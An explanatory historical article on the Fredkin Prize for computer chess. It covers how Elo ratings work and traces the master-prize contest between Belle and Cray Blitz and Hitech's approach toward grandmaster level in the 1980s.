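# The Fredkin Prize for computer chess: three milestones from master to world champion, 1980 to 1997

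## The three prizes and how chess strength is measured

The Fredkin Prize was a three-part award for chess-playing computers. The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin endowed it in 1980, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh held the money. The prize offered $5,000 for the first program to reach the rank of master (the master prize), $10,000 for the first to play at grandmaster level (the intermediate prize) and $100,000 for the first to beat the world champion (the champion prize). Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, took the master prize in 1983. Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon, qualified for the intermediate prize in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue won the champion prize in 1997.

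Throughout those seventeen years, chess players and computer scientists disagreed publicly about when a machine would beat the best human, or whether one ever would. The award dates make it possible to check their predictions. It is harder to determine whether someone who saw the first two prizes won could have predicted when the third would be. That depends partly on what each prize measured.

### Fredkin and the endowment

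Fredkin (1934–2023) left college after a year but was a full professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by 34, according to Alex Williams, whose obituary Tsai (2023) excerpted in *Edward Fredkin, RIP*. In between, he had been a fighter pilot and a programmer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to MIT CSAIL's *Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88*, and had started Information International, a company that wrote software for an early minicomputer. From 1971 to 1974 he directed Project MAC, MIT's research programme in time-sharing and artificial intelligence. The Computer History Museum's *Ed Fredkin* credits him with the trie, a tree-shaped data structure, and the Fredkin gate, a logic element that loses no information. It also lists chess among his research interests.

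Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, dates the prize to 1980. According to Marsland's survey of the field, *Searching for Chess* (1987), Carnegie Mellon acted as trustee and Hans Berliner ran the fund. Berliner was a computer scientist at the university and a former world champion of correspondence chess, in which players send their moves by post. Marsland compared the scheme to the Kremer prizes for human-powered flight, which also paid for feats nobody had yet managed.

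Marsland listed three awards in 1987, but it is less clear that there were three in 1980. Williams's obituary mentions only a $100,000 award for a program that could win the world championship. The best early evidence is a newspaper report from August 1982, before any award had been made. In *Computers near supremacy across the chessboard*, Kristof (1982) described a single $100,000 prize whose interest paid for other prizes and competitions in computer chess. That is plausible, because short-term US interest rates averaged more than 10% in each year from 1980 to 1982. At market rates, $100,000 would have earned about $10,000 a year, enough for the intermediate prize in one year or the master prize in six months. The same fund supported a yearly match, with $1,500 at stake, between the best computer at the time and a human with a similar rating.

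Most likely, then, Fredkin endowed the champion prize and its income funded the two smaller ones. Neither Kristof nor Marsland says when the smaller prizes were created, and Fredkin may have planned all three from the outset. A notice that Amarel (1984) circulated as *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* refers to the recent payment of $5,000 for a master rating, so at least one of the smaller prizes must have existed by January 1984.

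Amarel's notice was mainly about a parallel prize for mathematics. The Fredkin Foundation eventually set up three awards for theorem proving by computer. The top award, the Leibniz Prize, was for a "substantial" theorem in whose proof a computer had played a major role. Deciding what qualified took considerable judgement. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, the foundation asked the society to appoint a committee, which had to weigh, among other things, whether a good journal would want the result. The chess prizes required far less judgement because chess federations already published a numerical rating for every regular tournament player, which a prize-giver could use.

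### How a rating works

The winner of a tournament game scores one point, and a draw gives each player half a point. The Elo rating system uses these scores to measure a player's strength. It is named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor who designed it for the United States Chess Federation (USCF). The international federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1971, as Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

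The system rests on one assumption, that the difference between two ratings fixes the share of the points each player should expect. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Suppose A's rating is 2500 and B's is 2400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.562. Dividing 1 by 1 + 0.562 gives about 0.64, so a player with a 100-point advantage should take about 64% of the points. This differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. Over 100 games, A could score 64 points by winning 64 and losing 36, or by winning 40, drawing 48 and losing 12.

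Only the gap matters, so a player rated 1500 should do as well against one rated 1400 as any other player with a 100-point lead. Each extra point adds less to the expected score as the lead grows. A 200-point lead predicts a score of 76%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. The 400 in the formula is a convention. Regan notes that the USCF first used a normal distribution, scaled so that a 200-point lead meant 75%, and later moved to the formula above, which gives almost the same answer. In practice, favourites with a 200-point lead score slightly less than 75%. Regan attributes this to uncertainty in the ratings, since some highly rated players have been lucky and their true lead is smaller than the published one.

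After each event the federation compares a player's score with what the formula predicted, and changes the rating by the difference times a factor called K. For example, a player rated 2400 who meets four opponents rated 2500 is expected to score 4 × 0.36, or 1.44 points. If the player scores 2.5, the surplus is 1.06, and with K at 16 the rating rises by 17. A larger K makes a rating respond faster to recent results but also makes it less stable. FIDE's K for beginners and young players is four times its K for anyone who has ever reached 2400.

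A performance rating answers a different question. It ignores what the player's rating was beforehand and looks only at a chosen set of games: what rating would make the actual score the expected one? When all the opponents have the same rating Rc, and the player scores a fraction p of the points, the formula turns round to give

performance = Rc + 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A player who scores 16 points from 25 games (64%) against opponents rated 2400 has a performance rating of 2500. Scoring 17 would raise the rating to about 2530, and scoring 15 would lower it to 2470. The formula gives infinity for a perfect score, so federations use a modified version for that case.

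That sensitivity matters because the intermediate prize came to depend on a run of 25 games. If a player of fixed strength wins 40% of its games, draws 48% and loses 12%, luck alone will make its performance rating over 25 games vary with a standard deviation of about 50 points. Over five games, the standard deviation is above 100 points. And if any 25 consecutive games count, a machine that plays hundreds of games has many such runs, and the best of them will overstate its strength.

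Federations deal with the same problem by calling a newcomer's rating provisional until it rests on enough games, and established after that. A provisional rating can rise sharply after one good weekend, while an established one moves slowly. The difference mattered for the master prize. In 1982 Kristof described a program as "a provisional master", but the $5,000 was still unpaid.

### Ranks, titles and two scales

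Players talk about strength in round numbers. The last column of the table below applies the formula to a champion rated 2760, roughly the FIDE rating of world champion Garry Kasparov at the end of 1988. The column treats every rating as a FIDE rating.

| Rating | What the number stands for | Expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 2200 | Master | 4% |
| 2400 | Senior master (USCF); the rating FIDE requires for its international master title | 11% |
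| 2500 | Grandmaster level; the rating FIDE requires for its grandmaster title | 18% |
| 2600 | "Strong grandmaster", in players' talk | 28% |
| 2760 | The champion | 50% |

A USCF master is a player whose rating has reached 2200. Grandmaster is a title that FIDE awards for results of a set standard in several qualifying events, against enough strong opponents, and it also requires a sufficiently high rating. Players keep the title for life even if their ratings fall, so some grandmasters are rated well below 2500. There have also been players rated above 2500 who did not hold the title. In the late 1980s FIDE declined even to rate machines, so a program could play at grandmaster level but could not earn the title.

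A computer could have a USCF rating, because the American federation rated computers that entered its tournaments. But Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Thought's builders, estimated in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for artificial intelligence researchers, that USCF ratings had come to be about 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE ratings. Kasparov's FIDE rating of 2760 would therefore have been 2830 to 2860 in USCF terms, and a USCF rating of 2500 was worth only 2400 to 2430 on FIDE's scale. Against Kasparov, a player rated 2500 by FIDE would be expected to score 18% of the points, and one rated 2500 by the USCF only 11% to 13%.

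"2500" by itself was therefore ambiguous, and descriptions of the intermediate prize vary. In 1987 Marsland described it as being for "the first Grand Master program", which could refer to a title, a rating or a style of play. Hsu gave the requirement as a performance above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gave it as a USCF rating of 2500 and remarked that players who reach that rating may reasonably hope to become grandmasters. Time magazine wrote of a "grand-master rating", although strictly there is no such rating. The Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* gives the requirement as "Grandmaster level (above 2400)". The 2400 may be a slip, or it may be the American 2500 converted to FIDE's scale.

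Hsu's wording is the most useful of these because it is the most exact and came from someone claiming the money. It also sets a different test from Marsland's 1991 wording. A performance rating covers only the 25 games, whereas a published rating also reflects earlier results, so a fast-improving machine could reach the required performance rating before its published rating caught up. Berliner's *Rules for Awarding the Fredkin Prize for Chess* appeared in a computer-chess journal in 1991, when only the champion prize was still open.

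The three prizes are surprisingly evenly spaced on the USCF scale. The intermediate prize, at 2500, is 300 points above master, at 2200, and Kasparov's 1988 level was another 330 to 360 points higher. The prize money doubles at the first step and grows tenfold at the second. The Elo formula can't be used to determine whether gaining a point takes the same effort at 2700 as at 2300.

### A rating, or one opponent

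The champion prize did not use ratings, and descriptions of its condition also vary. In 1982 Kristof wrote of the first computer to win the world championship, and in 1987 Marsland wrote of "achieving world champion status". Taken literally, either would have required FIDE to let a machine compete for its title. In 1997 Peterson described the condition as beating a world champion in a regulation match, meaning several games at tournament time limits rather than a single game or fast chess. Such a match is much easier to arrange because it needs the champion's agreement but not FIDE's.

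A short match also measures strength less precisely than a rating does. If about half of all games between a machine and the champion ended in draws, a machine exactly as strong as the champion would win a six-game match only about 39% of the time and tie another 22%. A machine 100 rating points weaker would still win about one match in eleven. So a machine could win the prize somewhat before it was the champion's equal, or some years after, depending on how the games went and how often the two sides met.

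The larger uncertainty was how often programs and the best human players would meet. A program's owners could pursue the two lower prizes more or less at will. They could enter tournaments that accepted computers, and if the results were poor, repair the program and enter again. No particular player had to consent, and each event added games to the record. Regan observes that programs had few chances to play the very best humans, which is partly why designers had to estimate their machines' strength on the human scale. The $100,000 champion prize allowed only one opponent at a time, the reigning world champion, who had a title to protect and a fee to negotiate. He could decline, ask for different terms, or wait, and a program could not win the prize by beating other grandmasters.

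## The master prize, 1980 to 1983: Cray Blitz and Belle

The Fredkin fund staged a match before it paid out any of the three prizes. On 18 and 19 August 1980, at Stanford University, the program CHESS 4.9 played a human opponent with a similar rating. CHESS came from Northwestern University, and its earlier versions had dominated computer tournaments in the 1970s. In 1978, version 4.7 had lost a match to David Levy, a British international master, by 4.5 points to 1.5, but it won one game. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) lists that win as the first computer victory over a master.

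The Stanford match was the first of the fund's challenge matches. Pairing a program with a human of the same rating tested whether the Elo formula, which Elo designed for people, also applied to programs. The formula predicts an even score, but a program might collect most of its points by punishing blunders, and then do badly against someone of the same rating who made few. Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec tried to place programs on the human scale by comparing the scores of several programs and players of known strength on 24 test positions. According to Regan, the results broadly agreed with a rating chart that had CHESS 4.9 at 2050 and Belle at 2150, though the data were few.

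Two days leave time for about two games at tournament speed, too few to show much about which player is stronger. If equal players draw half their games, a two-game match between them still produces a winner five times in eight. So no score at Stanford could have shown whether CHESS 4.9 deserved its rating. A long series might have, and Berliner seems to have expected one. He titled his report that October "First Fredkin challenge match", according to dblp's listing of *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 73* (1980), and AI Magazine's *Vol. 2 No. 2* (1981) carried another report by him, "The Fredkin Challenge Match". At two games a year, though, a series of 25 games would have taken more than a decade, and tournaments were a much faster way to measure a program's strength.

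### Forecasts in August 1982

By the summer of 1982 the best programs played at master level or slightly below and could beat more than 99% of chess players, according to a Washington Post article by Kristof that the Minneapolis Star and Tribune printed on 24 August. Kristof quoted three experts on when, if ever, a machine would beat the world champion, and their answers ranged from eight years to never.

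Berliner, the most optimistic, had no doubt that someone would win the champion prize before the end of the century, and guessed it would happen around 1990. Kristof reported no argument for the date. Berliner knew both chess and computing firsthand, but he was also running the prize.

Robert Hyatt taught computing at the University of Southern Mississippi and had written one of the two strongest programs in the country. He called a computer victory inevitable and thought it would probably come within 20 years, or by 2002. He gave no technical reason for this. His only argument was for his assumption that people would keep playing chess afterward, since they still hold the Kentucky Derby even though they have cars.

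Only Edmar Mednis, an international grandmaster from New York, explained his forecast at any length. He thought computers would never challenge the best players. He argued that good chess depends on judging which positions are better, and that players often rely on intuition to decide whether to push a pawn or accept a sacrifice. General principles lie behind this intuition, he said, such as controlling the centre and keeping knights away from the edge of the board, but a programmer can't turn them into fixed rules because any position may be an exception. Mednis granted that computers were superb at looking several moves ahead and at avoiding some kinds of stupid mistake. But he doubted that this would enable them to match the best players, because each improvement would be harder than the one before, just as a person who can run a mile in four minutes can't necessarily run it in two.

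Mednis argued that a program can't acquire positional judgement and, separately, that progress slows as strength increases. The second claim could be true even if the first were wrong. Programmers could also measure whether progress slowed, and one of them already had, as described below.

In 1968 Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. He renewed the bet in 1978, but for only five years, and by August 1982 nobody had taken it up. His business partner, Kevin O'Connell, told Kristof that Levy had not offered ten years because his company made computer games and its own programs would soon be able to beat him. Levy therefore thought that a program might well overtake an international master by 1988. Kristof summarized expert opinion more vaguely, writing that a computer would be champion in "10 years or 20 or 30 or longer".

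### Cray Blitz in Mississippi

Hyatt's program was Cray Blitz, which he wrote with Albert Gower, also of the University of Southern Mississippi. It ran on a Cray supercomputer, then the fastest kind of machine on sale. Harry Nelson, a programmer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came across the program in 1981 and compared it with the version of CHESS the laboratory had been running. According to the laboratory, he found that Cray Blitz played better chess but ran more slowly, because its code did not make good use of the Cray. He offered to speed up the program and joined the team.

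Cray Blitz's claim to master rank rests on the 1981 Mississippi state championship, where it won all five of its games. On the Chessgames.com page *Cray Blitz (Computer)*, a contributor who copied one of the games from Levy and Monty Newborn's book *How Computers Play Chess* gives the program's performance rating as 2258. It beat the defending champion, Joseph Sentef, who was rated 2262. Another contributor remembers him as the only master in the state at the time.

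The game against Sentef lasted 55 moves. He lost it in the endgame, on move 47, when he made a king move that allowed a short combination. Cray Blitz gave up its rook for a bishop, then used its own bishop to attack White's king and remaining rook at the same time. Mednis thought computers excelled at this kind of chess.

Cray Blitz's five straight wins gave it a performance rating of 2258. The ordinary formula doesn't work for newcomers with a perfect score, so the USCF traditionally credited each win with the opponent's rating plus 400 points. If the 2258 was calculated this way, the five opponents had an average rating of 1858. Sentef was rated far above that, so the other four would have averaged about 1757, well below master level. A player with a true strength of 2000 would win all five games at most 7% of the time, and one with a true strength of 2200 at most 30% of the time. The result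 is decent evidence that Cray Blitz was stronger than 2000, but five wins aren't enough to tell 2150 from 2250.

It is also unclear who won the state title. Kristof called the program the state champion, but the contributor who remembered Sentef recalls that the title went to an expert (rated 2000 to 2199) who had refused to play the computer. They may both be right, if the program finished first and the organisers gave the title to the best-placed human. The answer does not affect the program's rating. The refusal points to a practical difficulty with entering programs in tournaments, since opponents could refuse to play them.

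Cray Blitz may have been the first program to beat a master in a rated tournament. Hyatt later described it as the first on record to beat a master in anything but blitz, or very fast, chess, but CHESS 4.7 had won a game against Levy in a special match three years earlier.

### Belle and its hardware

Belle came from Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. Ken Thompson, better known for his work on the Unix operating system, wrote the software, and Joe Condon designed the hardware. Thompson began in 1972 with an ordinary program on a minicomputer. In 1976 Condon built a circuit that listed the possible moves in a position, and by 1978 they had added circuits that evaluated positions. This second Belle examined about 5,000 positions a second. The final version, completed in 1980, averaged around 160,000.

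Speed mattered because chess programs choose a move by searching ahead. The program considers each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to a chosen depth, measured in plies (moves by one side). It scores each final position, mainly by counting the pieces, and then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a full search to eight plies would reach about 2.25 trillion final positions. At 160,000 positions a second, choosing one move would take more than five months.

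Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It turns to a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins a knight. It can drop the second move at once, because it doesn't matter whether some other reply would be even worse. The saving is greatest when the program happens to examine the best moves first, which cuts the number of final positions to about twice the square root of the full number. For eight plies that is about 3 million, which Belle could examine in about 19 seconds. Real programs need longer, because they don't always examine the best move first and they also follow exchanges of pieces beyond the chosen depth, but tournament play allows about three minutes a move.

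Belle did most of this in purpose-built circuits. Three circuit boards generated moves and four evaluated positions. The move generator had circuitry for each of the 64 squares, so it could process the whole board at once. A small general-purpose computer controlled the hardware. In bigo's online discussion *Question about Program called Belle*, a contributor who is evidently Hyatt recalled that this computer handled the first two plies in software and the circuits handled the next six.

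Belle's circuits were fast but inflexible. Hyatt wrote that they could put captures in a sensible order but could not use more refined ways of guessing which move to try first. By his account, Cray Blitz examined only about 20,000 positions a second in 1983, an eighth of Belle's speed, and still searched one ply deeper. Hyatt was a rival recalling this many years later, but Marsland (1983) also reported in *Albertan Ties for Second in World Championship!?* that Cray Blitz and another supercomputer program had out-searched Belle that autumn.

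### What Belle showed about the forecasts

Thompson measured how much stronger Belle played when it searched deeper. He played copies of the machine against each other, with one searching a ply deeper, and converted the scores into rating differences. Regan puts the gain at about 200 points for each extra ply. When Thompson and Condon extended the experiment, they found that the gains shrank beyond a depth of seven.

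These results bear on Mednis's second argument. On the USCF scale, a master was more than 600 points below the level Kasparov reached in 1988. At 200 points a ply, a program would need to search about three plies deeper to close that gap. With good pruning, each ply multiplies the work by about six, so three more plies would require a machine roughly 200 times as fast. Anyone who expected computers to keep getting faster could expect them to reach that speed eventually, which makes Berliner's and Hyatt's confidence easier to understand. But the shrinking gains beyond seven plies support Mednis's objection, and in 1982 nobody knew how far they would shrink. Self-play is also an imperfect guide, because a machine that searches one ply deeper than its twin catches exactly the mistakes its twin makes, while a human opponent makes different ones.

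Thompson had some evidence on Mednis's first argument too. He had computed the best play in every position where a king and queen face a king and rook. Human players believed that the rook had to stay close to its king or the queen would capture it. Thompson's table showed that the rook could often leave its king safely and hold out for as long as 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Belle. Browne failed at his first attempt, studied the ending at length, and at his second captured the rook on move 50, the last that the rules allowed. Thompson had disproved a principle that experts took for granted by calculation, without programming intuition into the machine. But his table covered only four pieces, and no one could compute one for all 32.

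A game from early 1983 is closer to what Mednis had in mind. Dana Mackenzie, then a mathematics student at Princeton with a rating of 1989, beat Belle in a team tournament. Late in the game, Belle used its bishop to protect a pawn. Its evaluation improved to less than one pawn behind, although its position was lost. The bishop could not stop Mackenzie's pawn on the far side of the board from becoming a queen. Mackenzie could see this without working out the moves, but the promotion was too many plies ahead for Belle to find, a weakness programmers call the horizon effect. Thompson later sent him a printout of Belle's preferred move at each depth for an earlier position in the game. Belle had favoured one rook move at three to five plies, another at six and seven, and the first again at eight. Mackenzie considers the move it rejected better.

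One such defeat is weak evidence against Belle's rating. Under the rating formula, a player rated 1989 should score about 23% against one rated 2200, so such losses should happen regularly. Belle had dominated other programs. It won the world computer championship in 1980 and, by the time the next one began in October 1983, had won the last three North American championships. Cray Blitz finished second to it in the 1981 event and tied with it in 1982 but lost the tie-break.

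### New York, October 1983

The fourth world computer championship brought 22 programs from eight countries to New York for five rounds. Marsland, whose own program tied for second place, reported within weeks that the USCF had recognised Belle at the event as the first program with an American master rating and presented a certificate. The Computer History Museum's photograph *Thompson and Condon receiving Fredkin prize* (1983) shows Thompson holding a plaque at the front of a room with Condon beside him, and the museum's description places the scene at the same championship. The notice Amarel circulated three months later names both men as the winners.

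Belle scored 3 points out of 5 in the tournament and shared sixth place with three other programs. Cray Blitz, the other candidate for the master prize, scored 4.5 and took the world title from Belle. Hyatt remembers beating Belle in the last round. Thompson and Condon collected the master prize for Belle at the same event.

### Dating the first milestone

Later accounts give several years for Belle's master rank. Regan writes that Cray Blitz achieved the first master rating in 1981 and that Belle followed soon after. The Computer History Museum's *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson* (1982), the description of another photograph, says that in 1982 Belle became the first machine to earn a USCF master's rating. Most general histories give 1983. The dates conflict much less when matched to different events.

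| Event | Cray Blitz | Belle |
|---|---|---|
| Rating first passes 2200 | 1981 | 1981 or 1982, most likely |
| Enough games for an established rating | Not by October 1983 | By October 1983 |
| USCF recognition as a master | Not by October 1983 | October 1983 |
| Fredkin master prize | Never | October 1983 |

The date when Belle first passed 2200 is uncertain. Mackenzie recalls that it "had just become" the first computer with a master rating when he played it in his first tournament of 1983. That fits the museum's date of 1982, but not the idea that Belle first passed 2200 at or shortly before the New York championship. In a second online discussion, Lee's *Silly question*, Hyatt thought that Belle had reached 2200 somewhat before Cray Blitz, or perhaps in the same year, which would mean 1981 or earlier. Kristof's article is the only one of these sources from before 1983. He described Cray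 Blitz as a provisional master and said that Belle played even better, but he did not give Belle a rank.

Sources also disagree on Belle's rating. Hyatt remembered it as about 2208, LLNL and many general histories give 2250, and at least one chronology has 2263. These could all be correct at different dates. By the usual account, Belle scored 8.5 points from 12 games at the 1983 U.S. Open, for a performance rating of 2363, which implies that its opponents averaged about 2210. A player rated 2208 would expect 6 points against them, so Belle finished 2.5 points above expectation. With a K-factor between 16 and 32, its rating would have risen by 40 to 80 points, to between 2248 and 2288, a range that includes both 2250 and 2263.

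This reconstruction conflicts with the score Regan lists for Belle at the same tournament, 5.5 from 10. Two more games could not have brought that to 8.5, so one of the two scores must be wrong. If Regan's is right, Belle's rating would hardly have moved. Another possible explanation for 2250 is that someone confused Belle with Cray Blitz, whose rating Hyatt gives as 2250 in one discussion and 2254 in the other.

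### Why Belle and not Cray Blitz

If the master prize had gone to the first program with any rating above 2200, Hyatt's team would have had a strong claim from 1981. The exact rule cannot be found. The closest wording is in Amarel's notice, which describes the winner as the first computer system "to achieve a Master rating in tournament chess". That phrase sets no minimum number of games and, read literally, would cover a provisional rating too.

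Hyatt's explanation is that Cray Blitz had not played enough games. In bigo's thread he recalled that the USCF awarded its master certificate only for a rating based on at least 24 tournament games, because matches did not count for computers. Belle had met that requirement by the time of the New York championship. Cray Blitz had a rating of 2250 but was about five games short.

Hyatt's account calls for some caution because he was writing from memory at least two decades later, and in the same thread he had to correct his figure for Belle's speed from 5,000 positions a second to 160,000. Regan says that the USCF treats ratings based on 25 or fewer games as provisional, a slightly higher threshold than Hyatt gave. But Hyatt had no obvious motive to invent a rule under which his own program lost. Kristof called Cray Blitz a "provisional master" in print fourteen months before the award, which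 confirms that its rating was unsettled in 1982 and that people following the subject cared about the distinction. Belle received the USCF's certificate and the Fredkin money at the same event, which suggests that the fund waited for the federation to declare a program a master.

The main alternative is that Belle was first by any measure. Hyatt's second recollection, that Belle may have passed 2200 before Cray Blitz did, allows this, but Regan's chronology puts Cray Blitz first. If Belle was first, the number of games would explain why Thompson and Condon had to wait until 1983, but not why they won. The established-rating explanation is better supported, and it holds whichever program passed 2200 first.

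Belle would also have accumulated games faster because it was a self-contained machine that Thompson could bring to a tournament. The Bell Labs team used Belle as its third board in a match against Princeton. Cray Blitz needed time on a supercomputer, usually reached by telephone. In New York it played on a Cray in Minnesota, and the organisers scheduled rounds for evenings and Sundays so that teams could get computer time. The telephone bills for the whole event came to $45,000. Few weekend tournaments in Mississippi could have offered anything similar. Both programs also met opponents who did not want to play them. Mackenzie remembers that most American tournaments admitted computers, but an individual player could usually ask not to face one.

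The number of games is a poor measure of which program was stronger. Cray Blitz had played about 19 rated games. Chance gives a performance rating a standard deviation of about 57 points over 19 games and about 51 over 24, so five more games would have made Cray Blitz's 2250 only slightly more reliable. Belle's rating, if it was 2208 when the program qualified, was only 8 points above 2200, far too small a margin to show that its true strength was above that level.

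Regan has estimated both programs' strength differently, by comparing their moves with those a much stronger modern program would choose. The estimate for Belle at the 1983 U.S. Open is 2180, with a margin of error of 300 points. For the New York championship, the estimates are 2070 for Belle and 2265 for Cray Blitz, with margins of 415 and 350. All three estimates are compatible with a strength of about 2200, and the margins are much too wide to rank the two programs.

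The choice of date affects how fast progress appears when measured by the prizes. Deep Thought qualified for the intermediate prize in 1988, so the step from master to grandmaster level took five years counting from the award to Belle, or seven counting from the tournament in Mississippi.

In 1984 Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion, played Levy, a player one rank higher, in a four-game match, the last under the bet he had renewed in 1978. Levy won all four games. Going by his 1971 FIDE rating of 2380, he was perhaps 200 points stronger, and by the formula he would have been expected to score about three points out of four. According to LLNL, Cray Blitz lost two of the games because of hardware failures, but Hyatt said afterwards that he didn't think his team could have won the match even without the failures.

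## Hitech falls short of the second prize, 1985 to 1988

After Belle, the next machine to set rating records was Hitech, from Carnegie Mellon, the university that held the prize money. Hans Berliner led the team that built it and also ran the Fredkin fund, so he was in charge of a $10,000 award that his own machine was competing for. The USCF calculated the ratings, which made this conflict of interest less serious.

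Hitech began tournament play in 1985 with a rating of about 2150. Berliner (1988), in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, gives its ratings as 2233 in October 1985, 2301 in December and 2359 in July 1986. After Hitech won the Pennsylvania state championship in July 1988, he estimated its rating at 2405. His estimates had never differed from the USCF's figures by more than 2 points. Hitech was now the first computer senior master and one of the top 150 players in the United States. The Chessprogramming wiki's *HiTech* dates its first rating above 2400 to 1985, but this is probably an error based on its performance rating of 2530 that year.

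Hitech was now 95 points short of 2500, but its progress had slowed. It gained about 200 points by July 1986 and only 46 in the next two years. Berliner thought the early ratings were too generous, because many opponents had not taken the machine seriously and had thrown away winning positions. His team also lost about a year rebuilding and debugging part of the hardware.

The Pennsylvania championship drew 46 players, eight of them masters. Before the last round Ed Formanek, an international master rated 2485, had won all four of his games, and Hitech had to beat him to take the title. Hitech won a pawn, but Berliner considered the position drawn, and for several moves neither side made progress. Then Formanek blundered on move 37 and let Hitech exchange the queens and rooks. He could probably still have drawn, but he made a second mistake, and Hitech found a win through a series of pawn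 advances. Berliner had not foreseen one of these moves, which Hitech took 16 seconds to choose.

Hitech scored 4.5 points from five games, which gave it a performance rating of 2507, above the level set for the intermediate prize. But a 90% score adds 320 to 380 points to the opponents' average rating, depending on the version of the formula, so Hitech's opponents must have averaged between about 2125 and 2190. That is below master level, and only one of them was rated near 2500. Five games against these opponents are weak evidence of grandmaster strength.

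### Search and patterns

Hitech searched only slightly faster than Belle, at about 175,000 positions a second. Its move generator had 64 chips, one for each square of the board. It differed from Belle mainly in how it evaluated positions.

An ordinary workstation controlled the search and ran a program called the oracle, which held Hitech's knowledge of chess. Before each search, the oracle analyzed the current position and selected patterns likely to matter, such as particular arrangements of pawns. It loaded these into circuits called pattern recognizers, which detected them in the positions the search reached and adjusted the scores. This can partly make up for the horizon effect, because a pattern can raise the value of a pawn that is sure to become a queen before it is promoted.

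Berliner (1987), in *Some Innovations Introduced by Hitech*, called the pattern recognizers "principally responsible" for the machine's success. He gave his best evidence in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* (Berliner, 1990), where he pointed out that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 without any increase in hardware speed. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had built a much faster rival at the same university, replied in the same online discussion that speed alone would lead one to expect a rating of roughly 2413.

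Belle is a problem for Hsu's argument, since it was almost as fast as Hitech and its rating never came near 2400. But patterns may not explain the whole difference, because Berliner's team had also improved the search, for example by making Hitech look further ahead when one move was clearly better than the alternatives. Hsu estimated that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than university machines would have been at the same speed. Something besides speed clearly mattered, though it may not have been the kind of knowledge Berliner had put into Hitech.

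In 1982 the grandmaster Edmar Mednis argued that programmers couldn't turn positional judgement into rules. Hitech's patterns were an attempt to do so, and they probably helped. Hitech gained about 260 rating points between 1985 and 1990, so the patterns and the better search together added at most that much.

### Results by class of opponent

After the rebuilt Hitech returned to play in August 1987, it played 48 rated games in the United States, with a performance rating of 2440. Berliner grouped the results by the strength of the opponent. The last column of the table shows how many points a player rated 2440 should have scored against each group, assuming that the four groups had average ratings of 2050, 2300, 2450 and 2600. These averages are guesses, but they imply an overall performance rating of about 2430, close to Berliner's 2440.

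| Opponents | Hitech's score | Share of points | Points expected at 2440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and below (under 2200) | 15–0 | 100% | 13.6 |
| Masters (2200–2399) | 14.5–6.5 | 69% | 14.5 |
| Senior masters (2400–2499) | 3–1 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Top 50 US players | 1–7 | 12.5% | 2.3 |

Only the last row includes many opponents at the level the intermediate prize required. If the top players averaged 2600, Hitech's performance rating against them was about 2260, some 180 points below its performance against masters. A player of 2500 strength would be expected to score nearly 3 points out of 8 against the top group. Hitech played 36 of its 48 games against masters and weaker players, so those games largely determined its rating.

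Eight games are a small sample. A player with a true strength of 2440 would score 1 point or less in such a series about one time in five, and a player of 2500 about one time in ten. The result therefore makes it unlikely that Hitech was already at grandmaster level, but it doesn't prove that Hitech had a special weakness against top players.

Berliner thought a machine would probably remain inferior to any class of players who could see further ahead than it could, and that players rated above about 2500 could still see further than Hitech. If he was right, Hitech's results against masters were a poor guide to how it would do against grandmasters, even though the Elo formula uses a single rating to predict both.

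Time's *In Chicago* describes one of these mismatches, at the National Open in 1988. Hitech won its first three games and then met Sergei Kudrin, a grandmaster who had already beaten it twice. On the twelfth move Kudrin offered a pawn. Hitech took it, which opened the board to his attack, and Berliner eventually resigned for it. Hitech still finished seventh, just behind six players who had tied for first. Its rating did not show that Kudrin had now beaten it three times.

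### The match with Arnold Denker

Hitech beat a grandmaster in September 1988. Shelby Lyman, who had presented world championship matches on American public television, organised a four-game match in New York against Arnold Denker, a former US champion. Hitech was rated 2407 and Denker 2410, according to *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* (Berliner, 1989). Hitech won by 3.5 points to 0.5.

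The Standard-Examiner's *Hitech doesn't throw any tantrums* (1988) reported that Denker was 74 and had spent weeks studying Hitech's games. He played cautiously in the first game and drew. He was worse for most of the second game but recovered to a drawn position, then blundered. He was exhausted and had played for more than five hours, though he could have adjourned until another day. Another blunder in the third game lost him a pawn, and he soon had to resign.

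The fourth game lasted only 23 moves. Hitech gave up a bishop to draw Denker's king into the open. Berliner writes that Denker had expected the sacrifice but had overlooked a quiet queen move three moves later, which Hitech had calculated before giving up the bishop. Denker said afterwards that the machine had given him "a real trimming".

The Chessprogramming wiki lists Hitech as the first computer of grandmaster strength, but the match didn't establish that. Denker was a grandmaster, but his rating was 90 points below 2500, and he was playing less than he had at his peak. He was still a strong player, though, and had just scored 8.5 out of 12 at the U.S. Open.

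A score of 3.5 out of 4 against an opponent rated 2410 gives a performance rating of about 2750, but the standard deviation of that figure over four games is about 125 points, and the calculation assumes that Denker played up to his rating. If he played at a 2300 level that week, a machine with a true strength of 2440 would win by at least this margin in about one match out of four. If both were at about 2410, the chance would be only 3% or 4%. The result therefore suggests that Hitech was stronger than its rating or Denker weaker than his, but four games are too few to tell which.

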